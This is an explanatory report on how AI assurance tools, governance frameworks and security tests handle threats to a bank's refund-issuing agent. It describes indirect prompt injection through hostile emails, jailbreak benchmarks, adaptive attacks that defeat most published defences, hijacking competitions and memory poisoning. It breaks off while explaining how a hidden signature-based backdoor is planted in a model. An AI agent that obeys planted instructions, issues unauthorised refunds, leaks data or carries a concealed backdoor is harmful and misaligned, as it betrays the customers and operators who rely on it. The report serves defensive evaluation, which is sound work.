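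Security isn't one of the seven stages. Adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, is listed within performance analysis as one of several kinds of accuracy evaluation. That classification is reasonable for an image-recognition test that measures how many altered pictures a model misreads, but it fits the bank's agent poorly, because testers also have to check which tools the agent can use and whether the surrounding software blocks a forbidden refund.

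Some auditors had noticed the imbalance. One, from a civil society group, wanted "tools that describe the non-fairness components of an audit". Another had to assemble open-source tools to cover explainability, privacy and transparency, and pointed out that this takes expertise.

Access was another common difficulty. Companies often require outside auditors to explain the purpose of a study before letting them use an interface to the system, which may compromise the results. One interviewee complained that companies usually admit only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. In a security test of the bank's agent, an auditor who sees only the agent's replies might miss an unauthorised refund recorded in the tool logs.

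Ojewale and colleagues searched mainly in English and recruited many interviewees through their own professional networks. They finished collecting tools in September 2023, before most of the current tools for AI agents existed, so their figures better reflect what auditors had available then than what exists in December 2026.

RAND Europe's *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI* (2024), a survey of tools in the UK and the US, notes that definitions of trustworthy AI overlap. It lists fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, safety and explainability as examples of typical characteristics, but not security. Someone could build a tool that covers those six thoroughly without considering an attacker.

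### Who uses the tools, and whether they work

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a review of the research literature that covers 226 tools that give concrete instructions. It records who each tool is for, which stage of an AI system's life it addresses, and whether its makers offered any evidence that people could use it or that it had the intended effect.

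Only 82 of the tools (36.3%) came with evidence of validation, and even a hypothetical case study or a test of the tool's code counted. The reviewers didn't test the tools themselves, so a tool counted as validated may never have improved a real system.

Of those 82 tools, 78.0% addressed developers' work, compared with 18.3% for organisational leaders and 11.0% for the people who use a system's output. About half addressed collecting data, processing it or testing the model. Only 19 tools (23.2%) addressed deployment, and 22 (26.8%) addressed monitoring afterwards.

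This distribution is unhelpful for the bank, which bought its model from a supplier and so has little use for many of the tools for collecting data and training models. Its most important security decisions concern deployment, such as which accounts the agent can open, who approves a refund and what happens when the software blocks one. The supplier could test the model thoroughly without knowing what permissions the bank would later give it.

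A Microsoft fairness checklist and the US Government Accountability Office's framework were the only two validated tools that covered every stage. Kaye and Dixon found a criticised measure in seven tools, including the Accountability Office's framework. Evidence that a tool is workable therefore doesn't guarantee that every method it mentions is sound.

### Security in the OECD catalogue

The OECD catalogue gives the broadest view of available tools. On 17 July 2025 it contained 938, including 24 trust or quality marks, which certify that a system or organisation meets certain criteria. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) compared the objectives listed for all 938 tools. Transparency was the most common, followed by fairness and robustness. Relatively few tools addressed digital security.

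The shortage extended to all three of the catalogue's categories: technical tools such as software, procedural tools such as checklists, and educational tools such as courses. Papademas and colleagues suggest that technical security tools may be rare because protecting a system often requires a solution specific to it. For example, a general tool can supply hostile emails, but someone at the bank has to specify which refunds would be wrong under its policy.

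The trust marks mostly covered checking finished systems and monitoring them in use, and covered planning and design much less. Papademas and colleagues compare this to software security before secure by design, when companies relied on testing products after building them. By the time the bank's agent was ready for a trust mark, the bank would already have decided to let it both read strangers' emails and issue refunds. An assessor could still object, but the bank might have to rebuild the product to fix the problem.

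More security tools have appeared since then. Of the 20 newest entries in the OECD catalogue on 19 November 2026, six dealt mainly with protecting AI models or agents, or testing them against attack:

- the unofficial OWASP checklist;
- a test environment for indirect prompt injection;
- security grades for the connectors that agents use to reach outside tools and data;
- a common protocol for connecting agents to software that screens their inputs and outputs;
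- Nvidia's tools for confidential computing;
- a benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety restrictions.

Twenty entries are too few to show that the overall balance has changed, especially as tools often appear several at a time. But they suggest that the scarcity in 2025 was due to a young market as well as a lack of interest.

The catalogue provides little information about whether its tools work or who paid for them. OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI*, the 2021 paper that set out its structure, explains that the framework isn't designed to assess a tool's quality or completeness. The framework has fields for the organisation that developed a tool, its maturity, its expected benefits and how its makers keep it up to date, but none for funding or validation results. A tool can therefore count as mature because several projects use it, even if no one has checked its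 results.

The current OECD submission form requires contributors to state their relation to the tool, which identifies makers who submit their own products, but it has no headings for funding or validation. Users can add accounts of their experience with a tool, but many entries may have none. In July 2025, the OECD's entry for the *IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, a well-known library that helps developers defend neural networks against attacks, had no such account.

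### Why a security label is weak evidence

Suppose the bank's supplier reports that the agent passed a test by an assurance tool that lists "security" among its objectives. The label may mean much less than the bank hopes, partly because security overlaps with other aims. The 2021 framework grouped "robustness, security, safety" as one principle, so a tool could have that label because it measures how well a model copes with poor data, which involves no attacker.

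The difference matters because attackers choose their inputs, while accidents happen at random. If a tester adds random spelling mistakes to 1,000 real complaints and the agent handles 999 correctly, that is an excellent result for ordinary customers. But an attacker who discovered the wording that caused the one failure could send it repeatedly.

The way entries get their labels is another weakness. The OECD accepts submissions from a tool's makers and third parties, and automatically collects popular projects from GitHub, a site where developers share code. ChatGPT fills in fields for these projects, such as their purpose and the relevant principles, and a later review checks the data quality. The OECD says its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but it also states in the catalogue's disclosures that it doesn't independently verify the "accuracy, completeness, or validity"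 of what third parties submit, and that a listing is not an endorsement.

Companies may still present a listing as a mark of quality. Adversa AI, which sells software that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, announced that its inclusion "signifies" that its product aligns with the OECD's principles. The listing doesn't establish that the product is good, though it may well be.

Some entries in the OECD catalogue don't assess AI systems. In August 2026, recent entries included an Amazon language model, a program that detects unusual water use in buildings, and an Australian government platform that gives public servants "secure access" to AI. A search for "security" could also return two CREST documents about how cybersecurity companies should use AI in their own work, neither of which tests an AI system's defences.

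A tool's description can also obscure its security purpose. In a table of examples, Kuehnert and colleagues describe PyRIT as tracking AI practices and analysing responsible development, but it is Microsoft's software for attacking generative AI systems to find their weaknesses. Counting labels may therefore understate the number of security tools as well as overstate it.

An accurate label can still cover the wrong threat. TrustedMCP, a directory that grades agents' connectors from A to D, bases its grades on public checks of authentication, maintenance, known vulnerabilities and the safety of data in transit. These checks are sensible, and a D might help the bank avoid a badly maintained product. But a connector with an A could still securely deliver a hostile email to the agent. Nvidia's confidential computing tools have a similar limit. They can help prove that the hardware running a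 model is genuine, but they don't affect which instructions the model follows.

A description of what a tool does is more useful than its label. The Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, one of the November entries, gives a mock support agent documents that contain hidden instructions. It runs five attacks on three models, with no defence and with each of four defences. A script uses the agent's replies and tool logs to distinguish attempts from successful harm. The bank can tell from this description that the tool addresses the threat it is worried about, but does not test the bank's own agent.

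## How well governance frameworks cover security threats

A governance framework is a written guide to how organisations should manage AI risks. Frameworks are easier to check than most assurance tools because anyone can read the whole text and compare it with a list of known threats. Would following a well-known framework to the letter have led the bank's staff to think about hostile emails?

### How researchers measure coverage

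Researchers usually choose a list of threats, score each framework against every threat, and combine the scores. For example, they might use four threats and a three-point scale, where 1 means little or no guidance, 2 means indirect guidance and 3 means specific guidance.

| Threat | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile email | 3 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 1 | 2 |
| Stolen model weights | 1 | 2 |
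| Tampered logs | 1 | 2 |
| Coverage (share of threats scoring at least 2) | 25% | 75% |
| Average score | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Framework B wins on both measures, but framework A would help the bank more, since hostile email is its main worry.

Gekker and colleagues argue that an AI security standard must specify which components need protection, what threatens them, and what counts as adequate protection in each context. Coverage scores mostly deal with the threats. A framework that names prompt injection and recommends a filter could score well, even though a filter alone wouldn't protect a bank that relied on it.

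### The 2025 audit of three frameworks

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, started from the frameworks' own wording and not from a list of threats. They released the study in February 2025 and revised it in July with the same headline figures. It covers three documents:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how an organisation can govern, map, measure and manage AI risks;
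- the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator;
- the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist on the ethical use of AI.

Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could compromise security if an organisation followed them as written. They dropped any concern they couldn't agree on. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.84 for the ICO toolkit, 0.88 for NIST's framework and 0.90 for ALTAI. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset, chosen mainly from the most serious concerns, and the researchers kept a reviewed concern only if at least three of the experts supported it.

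The team reported 136 concerns: 78 in NIST's framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. It traced 60 of them to processes that the frameworks didn't fully define and 33 to ambiguous wording. NIST, for example, didn't define "acceptable limits", which leaves the phrase as vague for the bank as "appropriate restrictions" in the 2023 guidelines. The ICO suggested that organisations map how data flows through their systems, but didn't require it.

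Each concern received a risk score:

risk score = probability × severity,

where probability runs from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent) and severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Suppose a framework tells the bank to monitor its suppliers but doesn't explain how. If the researchers rated the probability of harm at 4 and its severity at 3, the score would be 4 × 3 = 12, out of a possible 20. The study classes that combination as high risk.

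Madhavan and colleagues combined the ratings into four indices.

| Index | Calculation | NIST | ICO | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index | Average risk score | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Each root cause's share of the total risk score, averaged over the causes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | For each root cause, its share of the concerns × its share of the total risk score, then added up | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
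| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Share of concerns rated high or extremely high | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |

In one analysis, NIST's framework failed to address 69.23% of identified risks, the ICO toolkit left 80% of high-risk concerns unresolved, and ALTAI was the most vulnerable to attack of the three.

### What the audit's figures mean

The formulas support much weaker conclusions. The gap percentage is the share of a framework's recorded concerns that counted as serious. The ICO's 80% means that 24 of the 30 concerns recorded in its toolkit counted as serious, not that the toolkit dealt with the other fifth of its high-risk problems. NIST's 69.23% is 54 concerns out of 78. Because the researchers recorded only passages they considered inadequate, these percentages can't show what proportion of AI risks a framework handles.

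The percentages also conflict with other numbers in the paper. Its detailed discussion of each framework lists 49 serious concerns for NIST, 19 for the ICO and 17 for ALTAI, which would give nearly equal percentages of 62.8%, 63.3% and 60.7%. The conflict may be because the study's formula and its risk matrix rate some concerns differently. For example, a concern with a probability of 4 and a severity of 2 is high risk under the formula but medium under the matrix. The paper's recommendations give another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

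The attack vector index mainly measures whether the concerns share a root cause. Of ALTAI's 28 concerns, 19 came from under-defined processes, 5 from ambiguous wording and 4 from weak data protection. If every concern carried the same risk, the index would be

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51,

which is the published value. The same calculation gives the published values for NIST and the ICO too. A framework with a single trivial concern would score 1, the worst possible result, so ALTAI's 0.51 is poor evidence that its users are more exposed to attack.

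The average root-cause score is even less informative, because the shares always add up to 1 and their average depends only on the number of causes. The average is 1/3 for ALTAI, whose concerns had three causes, and 1/4 for the others, whose concerns had four.

The number of concerns isn't a good basis for ranking the frameworks. Reviewers have more sentences to criticise in a longer document, and Madhavan and colleagues link NIST's high total to its broader coverage. They also interpreted security broadly. Their real-world examples include the algorithm that predicted UK students' exam grades in 2020 and an Amazon recruiting tool that undervalued women, and neither case involved an attacker.

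The individual concerns are more useful than the indices because someone at the bank could go through the vague passages and write down what each should require for the refund agent.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) did start from a threat list. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a March 2026 response to a NIST request for information, they scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents share memory, pass messages and use tools on each other's behalf. They used a three-point scale like the one above and counted a threat as covered if the framework scored at least 2.

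| Framework | What it is | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Ten ranked risks for AI agents, with defences | 65.3% |
| CDAO toolkit | Generative AI guidance from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | Threats to agents and strategies for defending them | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems | 52.8% |
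| ENISA framework | Good cybersecurity practice for AI, from the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | General guidance on managing AI risks | 48.7% |
| DIU guidelines | Responsible AI guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit; the lowest score of the 16 | 6.2% |

The unofficial checklist in the OECD catalogue is based on the OWASP project's ten risks. The project covers 126 threats, or 65.3% of the full list, but it received the top score for direct and specific guidance on only 28 of them (14.5% of the full list). Its guidance on the other 98 was indirect.

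The 16 frameworks covered non-determinism least well, with an average score of 1.231. Non-determinism means that an agent can respond differently to the same input, so a hostile email that failed in the bank's test might succeed the next day. Most of the frameworks assume more predictable behaviour. Data leakage was second weakest, at 1.340. The CDAO toolkit scored highest in these two categories, but it averaged only 1.68 for non-determinism and 1.71 for data leakage.

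Nguyen and colleagues found that only five of the 193 threats were missing from every framework, so an organisation that combined several frameworks could find at least indirect guidance on the other 188.

The frameworks tended to do better where an agent's security resembles ordinary computer security. The US Defense Department's guide to AI cybersecurity risk, for example, is strongest on infrastructure, such as access control, audit logs and suppliers, but it has no control that applies to prompt injection through a web page.

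### Does any framework cover most of a category?

Nguyen and colleagues state in their abstract that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". This can't be true if coverage means the same thing as in the 65.3% figure, because if the OWASP project covers 65.3% of the full list, it must cover more than half the threats in at least one category.

The category averages confirm this. The OWASP project averaged 2.16 on identity and provenance, which has 19 threats. Uncovered threats score 1 and covered ones score at most 3, so if c is the share covered, the average can't exceed 1 + 2c. An average of 2.16 therefore requires c to be at least about 0.58, which means the project covered at least 11 of the 19 threats.

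The sentence in the abstract probably refers to a different result. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of all 16 frameworks, no category reached 1.6, the level they take to mean that most frameworks offer meaningful coverage. That threshold is only a rough guide, because more than half of the scores for memory poisoning, the highest category, could be 2 even though its average was 1.578. A safer summary is that no framework averaged 2 over the full list. The OWASP project came closest, with 1.798.

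### How well the frameworks match agentic risks

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares 18 frameworks with eight broad categories of risk. The three researchers work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, and disclose this interest. They recorded a close match between a framework and a category if anything in the framework corresponded closely to at least one risk in that category.

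| Category | Close match | Weaker match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |

Governance frameworks cover security almost as well as fairness, in contrast to assurance tools, where security gets little attention. But a framework can be rated a close match because of a single provision. The EU's AI Act is rated a close match for security partly because it requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but that requirement doesn't specify how the bank should restrict a refund tool.

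Most of the frameworks had no match for agentic AI threats, which include the misuse of tools and failures that spread between agents. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, was among the frameworks with no match, and the AI Act had only a weaker match. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say the gap exists because laws and standards take years to negotiate, whereas agents came into wide use in roughly 18 months.

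According to the paper's text, only frameworks from 2025 or later cover agents directly: the OWASP list, a Cloud Security Alliance profile, the AIUC-1 certification standard, and IBM's AI Risk Atlas. But the paper's table also shows a close match for AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks drawn from regulations and company policies. This exception slightly weakens the claim about dates, though most older frameworks still lack a match.

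A framework with no match for a threat can still help against it. Conventional access control would stop the bank's agent from opening other customers' accounts, even if whoever wrote the rule had never heard of AI agents.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also traced one risk, the leaking of personal information, from the frameworks to test results. The risk matched seven frameworks. The researchers then used published tests of an early version of GPT-4 in which the prompt contained people's email addresses. The model revealed none of the addresses when the prompt gave no example of such a disclosure, 51% of them after one example, and 84% after three. The risk would map to the same seven frameworks whichever of these rates applied to the bank's agent.

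### Problems with the lists and scores

A threat list reflects the interests and methods of whoever wrote it. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems. One professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI first reviewed these, and the researchers organised the results into 193 main items. Some of the detailed entries are hardly security threats, such as one about companies that store customer feedback separately for each agent and so miss common complaints.

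The instructions to the AI also put some frameworks at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues asked for threats that differed from those already documented for single AI systems, and wanted to avoid repeating what NIST had covered in publications such as its AI Risk Management Framework. They then scored that framework against the resulting list. Its score of 48.7% is therefore a poor measure of how well it covers AI security in general, though it may show how well it covers newer threats.

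If researchers leave a threat off their list, no framework's score drops for failing to cover it, so the omission is easy to overlook. They can look for omissions by comparing their list with someone else's. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared theirs with the 12 risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI. Their list covered seven areas directly and four partly, but lacked intellectual property.

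Scoring also requires judgement, especially when the wording is general. One reader might score EN 304 223's general requirement on adversarial attacks as indirect coverage of hostile emails, while another might score it as minimal. Such choices can greatly change the results, as the OWASP project's coverage would fall from 65.3% to 14.5% if indirect guidance didn't count. Madhavan and colleagues measured how far their researchers agreed, but Nguyen and colleagues give no such figure in describing their method. Even high agreement shows only that people applied the same rules consistently, since they could all have made the same mistake.

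The bank's biggest weakness is that it counts all threats equally. Only seven of the 193 threats are in the injection category, so a framework that ignored all seven but covered everything else would score 96.4% (186/193). ENISA's June 2023 framework is a fairly close real example. Nguyen and colleagues found that it contains no guidance on prompt injection, yet it covers 50.8% of their list and ranks fifth of the 16 frameworks.

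Weighting threats by expected harm would be better in principle, but the right weighting would depend on the system. Theft of the model's weights could be disastrous for the company that trained the bank's model but much less harmful to the bank. A single ranking can't suit both, so each would need to see the scores for individual threats.

### Were the frameworks meant to provide security?

Defenders of the frameworks can reasonably object that these studies judge them as security guides, which they weren't written to be. NIST's framework helps organisations manage many kinds of risk, the ICO toolkit protects people's rights over their data, and ALTAI promotes trustworthy AI. In the introduction to *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues accept this point, writing that they "do not suggest these frameworks fail at their original missions". They criticise organisations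 that use the documents as security guides. They describe this practice as common, but their audit didn't measure it.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly distinguish how an organisation manages risk, which is the main concern of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, from how a model behaves in a test. A bank could use either framework to decide who is responsible for the refund agent and who must approve changes to it. Those decisions matter for security, but the bank still wouldn't know from them whether the agent would obey a hostile email.

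Organisations also rarely rely on one document. Madhavan and colleagues assessed each framework in isolation and acknowledge that controls interact in practice. ENISA has argued that general standards, such as the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, can reduce some AI risks if organisations receive specific guidance on applying them. A bank that already limits access to customer records under such a standard gains little from reading the same advice in an AI framework, so it might not matter that ALTAI omits it.

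This is a good defence of the frameworks, but it doesn't justify a supplier presenting compliance with one as proof of security. If the ICO toolkit was never meant to assess whether an agent can resist attack, a supplier's claim to have followed it gives the bank very little evidence that its agent can.

### What the studies jointly support

The case for agent-specific guidance is fairly strong. Nguyen and colleagues scored individual threats, Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched broad categories, and both found that the OWASP project addresses agents more directly than most general frameworks do. This is unsurprising because the project was written for agents, but it still gives the bank a practical reason to use such guidance alongside its ordinary security standards.

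The evidence for exact rankings is much weaker. The OWASP project leads the CDAO toolkit by only six threats out of 193, so a few different judgements could reverse their order. Madhavan and colleagues' percentages are even less suitable for ranking, because their formulas don't measure what the headline claims describe.

When a supplier cites a framework, the bank should therefore ask what the framework requires for the threats that matter to the bank's agent, such as prompt injection and excessive access to tools, and which of those requirements the supplier has met. None of the three studies compared attacks on organisations that followed a framework with attacks on similar organisations that didn't, so it is unknown how much protection even the highest-scoring framework provides.

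## What security tests of AI systems can show

The most direct way to find out whether hostile emails would fool the bank's agent is to send it some. A single fraudulent refund proves that the agent is vulnerable. If no attack succeeds, the value of the result depends on which attacks the testers tried, how many times they tried them, and what they counted as a success.

### How a security test works

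Testers would normally attack a copy of the agent connected to fake accounts.

1. They define what the attacker wants, such as a refund that the records don't support or a look at another customer's letters.
2. They choose attacks. They can take these from a published collection, write new ones for this agent, or use software to generate variations.
3. They run each attack, preferably several times, because the agent can respond differently to the same email.
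4. They judge whether each attempt achieved its goal.
5. They report the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts.

Testers need the tool logs as well as the agent's replies to judge the result of a test, because the agent might promise a refund that the surrounding code then blocks, or deny one that it has already issued. For refunds, ordinary code can compare the log with a list of the payments that were due.

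Other goals, such as making the agent mislead a customer, require someone to read the agent's replies. Testers often use another language model for this, because a large test produces thousands of replies. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these automated judges can be fooled in much the same way as the models they judge. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

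The average attack success rate can also hide important differences between agents. Suppose testers send 20 hostile emails to each of two agents, ten times per email, and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed against each agent, a rate of 5%. One agent may have fallen for a single email all ten times, while the other fell once for each of ten different emails. An attacker who discovers the right email can exploit the first agent whenever they like. A useful report therefore gives results for each attack as well as the average.

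It should also say how well the agent handles honest customers. An agent that refuses every refund has an attack success rate of zero.

### What testing software automates

Several free tools automate parts of this process, but they do quite different jobs.

| Tool | Maker | What it automates | What the tester still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nvidia | Sends a library of known attacks to a model and checks the replies for signs of failure | Which failures matter for the product |
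| PyRIT | Microsoft | Rewrites attacks, for example by translating them, and can use a second model to continue an attack over several messages | The attacker's goal and what counts as success |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Runs evaluations, including of agents with tools, and records each step | Which tasks, attacks and scoring rules to use |
| Project Moonshot | Singapore's AI Verify Foundation | Runs benchmarks and attack modules through a web interface and produces a report | Which of the available tests suit the product |

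If the supplier tells the bank which version of garak it ran, the bank can look up the attacks that version contains. If the supplier says it used Inspect, the bank learns almost nothing about the attacks, because Inspect mainly runs whatever tests someone provides. For example, it can run the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, an adapted version of the AgentDojo benchmark that fixes some of the original's bugs. The bank could add its own refund tasks to such a package.

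PyRIT can continue an attack over several messages, which matters if a customer can keep replying to the agent. A test that sends only one email would miss an attacker who starts with a polite question and becomes more demanding later.

Scanners of model files, such as ModelScan and picklescan, read a file without loading it and look for calls to functions they list as dangerous. They can catch a malicious pickle file unless it uses a function that isn't on their list. They don't examine what the model has learned, so they would miss a backdoor in its weights.

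### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had the same independent probability p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If none of about 300 attack attempts succeeds, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

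| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes that rate would allow in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

At £100 a refund, 99 successes would cost the bank £9,900. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 attempts can't establish that.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled. If they drew all 300 emails from a collection published in 2024, the result is little evidence of how the agent would handle an email written next week by someone who has studied it.

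Repeating the same few attacks gives weaker evidence than making the same number of independent attempts. If the 300 attempts were ten emails sent 30 times each, and each email either always works or never does, the testers have made only ten independent attempts. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A judge that misses one success in five also weakens the evidence, raising the bound for 300 independent attempts from 0.99% to about 1.24%.

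In tests published in January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that real attacks fall somewhere between always working and succeeding at random. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which targeted an agent built on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers used indirect prompt injections with five goals. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on the first attempt. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

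About a fifth of the attacks never succeeded in 25 attempts, though practically all of them would have if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success. Some attacks were evidently very unlikely to work against this agent, while others needed only a few tries. The bank can't tell from an average success rate which kind its attackers will find, so testers should repeat each attack at least as often as a real attacker could.

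The 57% average also combined goals of very different seriousness, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. Making the agent download and run a malicious program was damaging and often succeeded. Stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that it is still worth defending against because of the potential damage. For the bank, a 1% chance of leaking every customer's address is much more serious than a 1% chance of a wrong £5 refund.

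Testing is more conclusive for limits that the bank enforces in ordinary code. A tester can try refunds of £100 and £101, read the few lines that compare the amount with the limit, and be fairly sure how the code will treat £102. The tester can't use similar reasoning to predict how a language model will respond to the next email it reads.

### What happens when attackers adapt

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. CAISI staff, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

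The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, including its simulated bank, so attackers may not need to know much about the bank's own system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and neither percentage is a good estimate for a current model. The comparison still matters because the earlier version of the model had been much more vulnerable to the known attacks. Anyone who retested with only those attacks would have seen a real improvement but could easily have overestimated it.

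Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. The reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of these defences, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the team's automated attack |
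|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted and untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to screen text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Also uses a separate detector | 71% |
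| MELON | Runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for suspicious tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's existing attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and the reported rate against Meta SecAlign had been 2%. The bank could have chosen any of these three defenses based on those figures.

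Most of the automated attacks worked by trial and error. A program proposed attacks, scored the results and used the promising ones to write better ones. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all. The comparison favours the participants because hundreds of them were trying different ideas, but real attackers can also be numerous.

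Nasr and colleagues also favoured the attacker by assuming plentiful computing power and, in attacks on the detectors, giving their program each detector's confidence score. Someone emailing the bank would not see that score, and few fraudsters would spend heavily on computing to win a £100 refund. The researchers tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much it would cost. The paper accepts that detectors can still be useful for stopping careless attackers.

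None of the 12 defences relied on the kind of fixed limits that CaMeL enforces outside the model, so the results don't show how well such limits would withstand attacks. Several of the researchers also worked on CaMeL.

A larger competition tested newer models about a year after CAISI's first study. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

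With so many attempts, one success is an easy threshold to reach. If the participants had divided the attempts evenly among the models, each model would have faced about 19,000, and a single success would be a rate of roughly 0.005%. Two other findings are more useful to a buyer: the models differed sharply in how often they failed, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. The bank therefore can't assume that paying for the most capable model will also get it the most secure one.

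In the competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, while attacks on weaker models were less likely to work on robust ones. One skilled person could therefore develop an attack on a robust model and share it with fraudsters who couldn't have written it. Testers can likewise try attacks that have already beaten the most robust models available.

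Even a serious adaptive test shows only that particular testers failed to break a defence with the time and information they had. If the bank's supplier reports such a result, the bank should ask how long the testers spent, how many attempts they made, and whether they knew how the defence worked. Two weeks of failed attempts by experts who had the design documents would be far better evidence than an afternoon with a standard set of prompts.

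### What agent benchmarks leave out

A benchmark may measure attack success well and still leave out much of what the bank needs to know. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, March 2026), a review of 50 papers, compared ten agent benchmarks with eight criteria for a secure agent platform. Six of the criteria were not tested by any benchmark, and the other two were only partly covered.

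| Criterion | What it would mean for the bank | Benchmarks that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability overreach | Does the agent use tools beyond its declared purpose? | 0 |
| Recovery time | How long does the bank need to recover from an attack? | 0 |
| Provenance | Can the bank trace each action and stored note to its source? | 0 |
| Plan changes | Does the agent need fresh authorisation if its plan changes? | 0 |
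| Audit records | Do the logs contain everything an investigator would need? | 0 |
| Revocation | How soon does the agent lose a permission that the bank withdraws? | 0 |
| Memory between sessions | Can a false note planted today affect a refund next month? | 1, partly |
| Efficiency with safeguards | How much honest work can the agent do with its protections on? | 3, partly |

AgentDojo is one of the ten benchmarks, so a supplier with an excellent AgentDojo score may never have measured how quickly it can shut off a compromised agent's access. That speed could matter more to the bank than a small difference in how often attacks succeed.

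Chen and colleagues chose the criteria themselves, and it is a little unfair to fault a benchmark for omitting things it was never meant to measure. Some of these criteria are also impossible to measure on many current systems. For example, a tester can't count how often an agent exceeds its declared permissions if nobody has declared them in a form that software can check. Researchers can also use a benchmark to answer questions its designers didn't include, as Debenedetti and colleagues did when they used AgentDojo to measure how much work an agent could do under CaMeL's restrictions.

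The bank could easily run several of the missing tests itself. It could withdraw the agent's access to the refund tool mid-task and time how long refund requests take to start failing. It could also plant a false note in the agent's memory, start a new session, and see whether the agent acts on the note. Memory deserves particular attention because, of the 12 defence systems Chen and colleagues examined, 11 controlled tool use in some way but none explicitly protected memory.

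The review's evidence is also fairly immature. Of its 50 papers, 37 were preprints and only one reported direct experience of running a system in practice. Researchers know much more about how agents fail in laboratories than about how companies detect failures and fix them.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

Some flaws could escape even a tester with a very large budget. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem gets larger.

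Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a small change to their application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. One of the two methods in the paper uses digital signatures, the same technique that developers use to protect model files:

1. The company takes an honestly trained model and adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the fine details of each application.
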